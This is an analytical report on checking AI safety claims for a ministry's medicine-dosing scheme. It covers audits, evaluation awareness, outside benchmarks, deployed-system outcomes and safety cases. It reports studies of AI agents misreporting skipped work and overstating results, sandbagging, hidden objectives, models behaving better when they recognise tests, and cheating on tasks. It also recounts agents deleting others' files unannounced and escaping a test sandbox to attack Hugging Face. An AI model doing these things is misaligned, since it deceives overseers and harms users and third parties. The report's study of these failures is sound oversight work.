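Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a stricter check that depends on people who already know the subject. They gave the main questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one agent per paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale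 from 1 to 6, one agent's paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests and drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. A reviewer who knew less about the question might have been more impressed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. The sample was only two papers, although a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

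Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents even dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's models had a numerical target to beat, while these agents had to satisfy reviewers. If so, the ministry should be particularly careful, because a promise of one harm per million also gives the AI a numerical target.

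The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with so many minor ones that the agents treated them all alike. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside AI tool was more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The experiment cannot show whether the stricter reviewers were any good, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

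Other experiments have tested whether AI agents do the checking they say they have done. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. The agent skipped some of the files in two-thirds of the runs, and in about four-fifths of those it did not tell the user. About half of all reviews were therefore incomplete without the user being told. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that overstated their work missed them almost twice as often as agents that opened everything.

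This kind of false report is easy to catch if someone keeps the records. A ministry that asked an AI to read 10,000 accounts of bad reactions could check by computer whether the AI had opened all of them, but it would be much harder to check whether the AI had understood them.

The rate of false reports depends a good deal on the task and on what counts as false. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents badly misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. That figure counts only severe cases, and the sessions were not set up to test honesty. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a December 2026 study that found integrity defects in 84% of 135 papers written by AI agents. None of the papers met every standard that scientists had set. The news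 report concludes that checking only the finished paper is not enough.

### Audits with a planted fault

An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a safe system or missed a fault. Planting faults beforehand is one way to tell which. Suppose the ministry secretly adds ten wrong doses to the scheme before a review, and the reviewers find eight of them along with four real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of the real errors too, so roughly one is left. Real errors may well be harder to find, in which case more than one remains. Even reviewers who find all ten planted errors could still be missing many real ones, since reviewers who miss a quarter of all errors would find all ten about once in 18 attempts.

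Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a whole AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model at Anthropic with a hidden aim: to get high scores from the automated systems that rate AI answers, even where those systems supposedly favored odd things, such as chocolate in recipes, including recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that did not know the aim then had three days to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed.

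This result only weakly supports the argument by Bucknall, Chan and colleagues that testers need more than black-box access. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with black-box access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The training data probably helped a lot, because it included documents describing the odd preferences that the model had learned to exploit, and such documents might not exist for a fault that nobody planted.

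A later audit game had a less encouraging result. Some guarantees rest on a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a model could undermine that claim by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. Studying the answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

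Further training was the most useful method. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task was enough to bring its performance back up. But the same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor could still use this method to measure what a model can do, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. The auditor would need permission to train the model, which requires more access than reading its weights and much more than asking it questions.

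Neither experiment shows how likely an audit is to find a fault in the ministry's own system. Researchers invented the faults to create a contest that could be won or lost, and they used only one hidden aim in the first experiment and a handful of models in the second. Repeating such experiments with many models and several kinds of fault would give a detection rate, which a ministry could use as it would use the false-alarm rate of a blood test.

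### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with good methods can get a misleading result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by counting how often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer mentions that it may be in a test.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in 1% to 2% of cases, and later experimental models in 20.6%. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Mentioning a test does not by itself show that the model would have acted differently if it had not known about the test. Experiments that directly changed models' awareness provide better evidence. Harmful covert behaviour became more common when researchers reduced awareness and less common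 when they increased it. So at least some of the good behaviour in those tests depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) studied a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or supervise its behaviour when nothing in the task raises the matter. A model can do this in ordinary use as well as in a test. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during parts of the training meant to make its o3 and later models more capable. The increase appeared in tests of ability, tests of alignment and games, so it was not limited to scenarios designed to tempt a model into bad behaviour.

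The size of the resulting error depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real conversations, recognises 43% of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. If it recognises tests at random, a tester would find 0.57 failures per 1,000 tests, 43% below the true rate. But the tests most likely to provoke bad behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised 999 of every 1,000 such tests, the measured rate would be 1,000 times too low. A system that harms one patient in 1,000 would then appear to meet the ministry's limit.

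When a model mentions being tested less often than its predecessor did, the drop is hard to interpret. The trade publication Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed as many and written about them less, and a tester who can read only what it writes cannot tell which. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

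One solution is to look at what happens inside the model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic has become more interested in this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens internally, people who read only the text will miss more.

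Anthropic's tools can now translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and the company uses monitors based on them in its products. But in December 2026 its interpretability team judged the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement is fairly credible because a developer has more reason to exaggerate what its tools can do than to understate it. For the ministry, a warning from such a tool would be worth investigating, but the absence of one would be weak evidence of safety.

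The ministry could avoid most of this problem by having the AI write a fixed table of doses and testing the table, because a table gives the same dose in a trial as in ordinary use. The AI might still have designed the table to do well in the planned trial, so the ministry would do better not to tell it which patients or measurements the trial would include. If the AI instead sets each dose afresh, the ministry has to consider how a trial differs from normal care and whether the AI could notice.

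### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiments described so far assume that checkers want to find faults and report them honestly. Auditors often have a reason not to, since the company they inspect may also hire and pay them. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial that changed auditors' incentives. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to submit a pollution audit every year.

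Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors were skipping some measurements.

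The researchers assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their results matched the repeat measurements more closely.

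Auditors reported that only 7% of the plants under the old rules exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but when the independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had just attracted more honest firms. Pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The researchers measured this about six months after the last audits, so the plants had not just cleaned up for the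 auditor's visit.

Some false reporting continued. At the plants under the new rules, 39% of auditors' readings for that air pollutant were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Their other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, but they expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, an auditor who was paid more but not rechecked would still be free to file a false report.

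| Change in Gujarat | How a regulator might copy it for AI | What would be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Pick from a list of qualified evaluators | The list has to be long enough, and evaluators need expertise in the system |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Charge developers a fee and pay evaluators from it | The work needed may be hard to estimate in advance |
| Unannounced repeats of 20% of measurements | Have a second team rerun some of the tests | The developer must keep the same version of the model available |
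| Higher pay for accuracy | Pay more when the two teams' results match | Matching opinions may only mean that both teams share a mistake |

The lesson about who chooses and pays the auditor seems likely to carry over to AI, because ordinary commercial pressure isn't specific to pollution. A developer that can pick its evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, much as the research agents favoured their most lenient reviewer. The size of the effect may not carry over. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing for small jobs, and measuring the same pipe or chimney again could expose a false reading fairly easily. An AI evaluator with a handful of very large clients might face more pressure, or might have more reputation to lose.

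Rechecking is likely to work best on results that another team can reproduce. If an evaluator reports that a model gave 12 dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions, a second team can ask the same questions and expect a similar number. Even if each report has only a small chance of being rechecked, a team that files many false reports is likely to face at least one recheck. If an audit team filed false reports on all 15 plants it could inspect in a year, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the team would have less than a 4% chance of avoiding every repeat visit. But a second team could not quickly recheck a judgement that the dosing AI has no hidden fault, or a claim that it harms at most one patient in a million. Rechecks might therefore push evaluators towards reporting whatever is easy to repeat.

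Better incentives also don't stop a system from behaving differently during a test. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance under both audit systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. The unannounced repeat visits partly addressed this. For AI, an evaluator could mix test cases into ordinary use at random times, although the model might still recognise them.

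Honest reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach this regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the plants furthest above the limit.

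## Safety claims compared with outcomes in deployed systems

An AI system in general use produces far more evidence about harm than any trial or audit could, but comparing that evidence fairly with the developer's safety claim takes preparation. The developer has to specify the claim in advance, because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a measure on which the system did well. Evaluators have to count both the harms and the people, miles or conversations involved, since 20 harms would be a good result among 50 million patients and a terrible one among 1,000. Without a comparison group, they can't tell how many of the harms would have happened anyway. Outsiders who can't obtain the data have to rely on the company's account of the results.

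Few AI products meet all of these conditions. Driverless taxis come closest.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles. The company publishes its crash record next to an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It gives differences and percentages for the first three outcomes below, and the counts are calculated from those figures.

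| Crashes that caused | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Nearly half of the difference in injury crashes came from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 against an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. The row for serious crashes contains only three, so the true reduction there could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

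The crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate than Waymo's own. Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because busy areas have more crashes. Waymo must report all of its injury crashes to the federal road safety regulator, but human drivers fail to report about 32% of theirs to the police. The company therefore raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

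Waymo cannot yet adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether the taxis make its streets safer. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a stricter comparison, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

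The company also chooses its own measures and sometimes changes them. In September 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), Waymo added data on serious injuries to one of its files, dropped a combined figure for Phoenix and San Francisco, and left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. Leaving them out doesn't seem to have improved Waymo's results, since the two places had only two reported crashes between them and neither hurt anyone. A list of outcomes fixed years in advance would still be better.

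The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, the researchers judged which of the others a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. People could disagree about borderline cases, but the count would have to triple, to about 200, to match the human rate.

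IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. For all police-reportable crashes, it found 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's current figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash, but they give very different impressions of how safe the taxis are.

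IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports from the companies and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. It also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, but those companies did not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven. The institute's president, David Harkey, thinks the present reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

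This evidence does not yet show whether the taxis reduce deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and fatal crashes are so rare that its record is only now becoming long enough to be informative. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse than the American average, slightly more than Waymo has driven. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Both figures use a national death rate that includes freeways, so the figures for city streets would differ somewhat.

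The crash record is also weak evidence about shared faults. A bad software update could reach every taxi at once, so the number of trials for that risk is closer to the number of updates than to 271 million. Waymo argues that its cars are "safe enough" in a safety case before each release. It doesn't present the crash record as proof of that claim, but uses it afterwards to check whether the process worked.

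### A hospital warning system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, supplies a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The first version was based on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

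Researchers usually grade sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model from three sites. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al.) reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

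At the alert level the Michigan team studied, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. In every 1,000 stays, the model would have caught about 23 cases, missed 47 and raised false alarms in 158 stays.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by hospital billing codes, a definition the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. The ministry could have the same dispute with the developer about its medicine. If the developer counted only the harms that hospitals bill for and the ministry counted every harm a doctor could identify, their figures would differ even if both reported them honestly.

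Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and got an AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. Outside tests listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model therefore reached its developer's figure in some places, but a hospital that relied on that figure could have been badly misled.

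Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own records and uses an international definition of sepsis. The second version seems to be much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But because of the local training, each hospital runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next. The study advises every hospital to run its own test.

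Even the new version produced many false alarms, which are hard to avoid when most patients don't have the condition. Suppose 5% of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly. The usual evaluation also misses repeated false alarms, because it uses only each patient's highest risk score during the stay. One false alarm about a patient therefore counts the same as 50, although nurses would soon start ignoring a model that raised 50.

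All these figures measure how well the model ranks patients. They don't show whether its alerts saved anyone. Testing that would require comparing similar wards with and without the alerts.

### Chatbots

Hospitals can use their own records to test a supplier's model without its help, but with chatbots, the company holds nearly all the relevant data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

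These people's distress doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. OpenAI had no comparison group to separate these possibilities. It also decided what counted as a sign, built the tools that searched for it, and held the conversation records. It warned that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. For example, if its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million.

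OpenAI reported that a new version of its model had cut undesirable answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That may well be true, but OpenAI also defined what counted as undesirable. Outsiders can't repeat the count, for the good reason that few users would want researchers reading such conversations. OpenAI could still publish its definitions in advance and let an independent team apply them to a random sample of conversations on the company's own computers.

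Courts may obtain some of this evidence first. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. If the allegations are proven, they will show that these harms happened, but not how often, because lawyers pick the worst cases.

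Collections of user complaints have the same limitation. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people rarely post about sessions in which their agent followed instructions. The reports show what kinds of things go wrong, such as agents deleting files, but they can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions had that count, though only for one kind of work.

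### Outside tests of released models

Outsiders can't see users' conversations with OpenAI's models, but they can test the models OpenAI sells. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

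*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals…* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports cheating in all of its own capability tests, so the problem isn't limited to Gray Swan's scenarios.

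A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less conclusive, because the 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. These scores are also hard to convert into a rate for ordinary use. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Someone whose daily work resembled that scenario would see cheating constantly, while most other users would never see it. The model may also recognise some scenarios as tests.

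A good score on one hazard doesn't imply a good score on another. Google's newest models did worse than the leaders on cheating but were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the models were reading. A low failure rate per attempt can also understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

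Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests exactly. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. The ministry could reasonably use the tracker to rule out a supplier whose agents cheat half the time, but the tracker would provide very little evidence about whether a dosing scheme from one of the better models harms one patient in a million.

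Cheating on a test can also affect people outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. A ministry that relied on its supplier to report problems might learn of them late, so it would do better to collect its own evidence.

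### A staged release of the dosing scheme

The ministry can decide how to count harm before the first patient starts, which is an advantage over everyone who has tried to reconstruct a safety record afterwards. It would publish its definition of serious harm, including harm from too small a dose, and keep the AI on the same version throughout. A lottery would assign some patients to the scheme and an equal number to a comparison group that keeps its current doses. Hospitals would send reports on both groups to an independent board, without going through the developer, and the board could stop the release.

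In a rehearsal, the AI could first calculate doses for 100,000 patients without anyone taking them, and pharmacists would investigate every large disagreement with the doctor's dose. This should catch the crudest errors, such as a confusion of units, before they could hurt anyone. Three stages of a year each would follow.

| Patients on the scheme | Stop at this many confirmed harms | Chance of stopping if the risk is exactly at the limit | If it is ten times the limit | If it is 100 times the limit |
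|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 2 million | 6 | 1.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rules would rarely stop a scheme whose risk was as low as promised, and would almost certainly stop a very bad one before it reached the whole country. They are less likely to catch a moderately bad one. A scheme with three times the promised risk, which would harm 150 people a year nationally, has a 45% chance of passing the last stage. Since each rule uses a running total for the year, the board could check it every day without making a false alarm more likely.

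The figures in the table apply only if doctors can tell when a wrong dose caused a harm. If they can't, and one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious harm each year for other reasons, a comparison with two million people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting about nine extra harms per 100,000 patients. That is 4,500 a year across the country, while the AI's guarantee allows no more than 50. The board would also need a stricter cut-off if it compared the groups repeatedly, because it would eventually find a difference by chance.

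The board should halt new enrolment, even if nobody has been hurt yet, when any dose exceeds the agreed cap or when the same unexplained error appears in two patients, which might be the start of a shared fault. It should also pause enrolment if many clinics stop sending reports, since unrecorded harms make a scheme look safe. Patients already on the scheme would return to their old doses under a doctor's supervision.

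If doctors' own dosing causes 500 serious harms a year and the scheme causes 50, as in the earlier figures, launching in stages over three years would allow about 1,330 serious harms that an immediate launch would prevent. The ministry could shorten the stages if it had good reason to think that most harms show up within weeks.

Harms that take years to appear are the main reason not to shorten the stages before the national launch, and even three years may be too short. Suppose the scheme damages the kidneys of one patient in 10,000, and the damage takes five years to show. The first 3,000 patients would probably include no cases. The next 100,000 would include about ten, but these would not show until three years after the national launch. If the damage was irreversible by then, about 5,000 people across the country would go on to develop it. Harm to children whose mothers took the medicine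 during pregnancy could take even longer to appear.

Other harms would appear late because their causes would arise only after the trial. A new antibiotic might interact badly with the medicine, or a hospital supplier might change how it codes kidney disease. The mistranslated codes in SystmOne lasted seven years in ordinary use. The ministry could limit the damage from changes to the AI by sending each update to 1% of patients first, but this wouldn't help with changes to other organisations' software.

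Scale can also cause harm. If the scheme used 10% more of the medicine than doctors do now, the two million patients in the last stage would raise national demand by only 0.4%, which no one would notice. A full launch would raise it by 10%, and pharmacies might run out.

The best protection against harms that appear slowly is to leave a comparison group of, say, a million people on the old doses for years after the launch. On the same assumptions about doctors' dosing, that group would suffer about nine additional serious harms a year compared with being on the scheme. Keeping the group on the old doses would become harder to justify the longer the scheme looked safe.

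## What developers disclose and what rules make them show

A ministry that releases the scheme in stages can count the harms itself, but it depends on the developer for almost all information about what happened before the first patient started. The developer knows which tests it ran, which went badly and what it changed afterwards. It could publish this as a safety case that outsiders can check claim by claim, or disclose only what the law requires.

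### How a safety case is built

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that the argument in a safety case has to be defensible and tied to a particular setting. The safety case's author starts with a top claim and keeps splitting it into smaller claims that would together make it true, until a test, a proof or a set of records can support each one directly. The author also lists the assumptions that the argument needs but the evidence doesn't establish.

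For the medicine, the top claim might be that if hospitals use version 1 of the scheme as instructed over the next year, it will seriously harm at most one in a million of the 50 million patients. A first sketch could support this claim with five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows its dosing rule and never exceeds the cap | A machine-checked proof | Hospitals run the same program that the proof covers |
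| The rule keeps blood levels in range | Measurements from several thousand patients | Other patients absorb and clear the drug in the same way |
| Blood levels in that range cause serious harm in fewer than one patient in a million | Older drug trials and the staged release | No harm takes longer to appear than the trials lasted |
| No single fault can reach most patients at once | A review of every data source that the clinics share | The reviewers thought of all of them |
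| Staff would notice a problem and stop the scheme in time | Drills with planted wrong doses | Real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones |

The proof in the first row could be close to conclusive. Most of the promised figure depends on the third row, which has the weakest support because no trial has followed enough patients to show a risk that low.

Doubts about the separate claims also add up. If the ministry is 95% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. Even then, the list could be incomplete. For example, no row covers a national shortage of the drug, which could hurt patients even if every claim were true.

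Developers of general-purpose AI don't yet claim to meet this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that the documents can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

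The guidelines cover training, whereas the ministry is concerned with use. There is still good reason to start before a model is in use, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test at the time. A Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail. The documents must cover the model's training, the barriers that keep it inside its test environment, and the systems that monitor it. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

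### Looking for support or looking for faults

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, and Haddon-Cave thought a competent one would have caught the danger. But this one left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

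Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the format encourages this, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. An author defending the fourth row of the dosing table would probably list all the shared data sources that passed review. Someone trying to hurt every patient at once might start with the codes for kidney disease, which every clinic uses without thinking about them.

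The Haddon-Cave inquiry recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Defenders can also point out that the bias is not unique to safety cases. A developer that runs tests without writing down an argument can be just as selective, and leaves outsiders with less to challenge. This seems right, but it only shows that a biased argument is better than none.

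The more useful reply is to have someone else attack the argument. Bu reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

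All the dissenters and veto-holders work for OpenAI, so much depends on whether they feel free to object. OpenAI has fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned over what sounds like a related problem. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture and its rush from launch to launch, and doesn't think another rule would fix the problem. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

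### What companies publish

Few outsiders will see a developer's internal safety case, so most have to rely on what the company makes public. The broadest survey of these disclosures, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each discloses, from the sources of its training data to the effects of its products. Seven companies supplied their own reports, the researchers searched for information on the other six, and every company could contest its score.

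The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers changed many of the questions in 2025 and four of the 13 companies were not in the 2024 edition. The new questions could easily explain Anthropic's drop of five points or Google's of six, but they are less likely to account for all of Meta's 29. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy its training used, but it had stopped doing so by 2025.

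The gaps matter more to the ministry than the totals. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, who uses their models, and what happens as a result. Outsiders need the last two to compare a safety promise with the outcome. Most companies publish many test results, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers.

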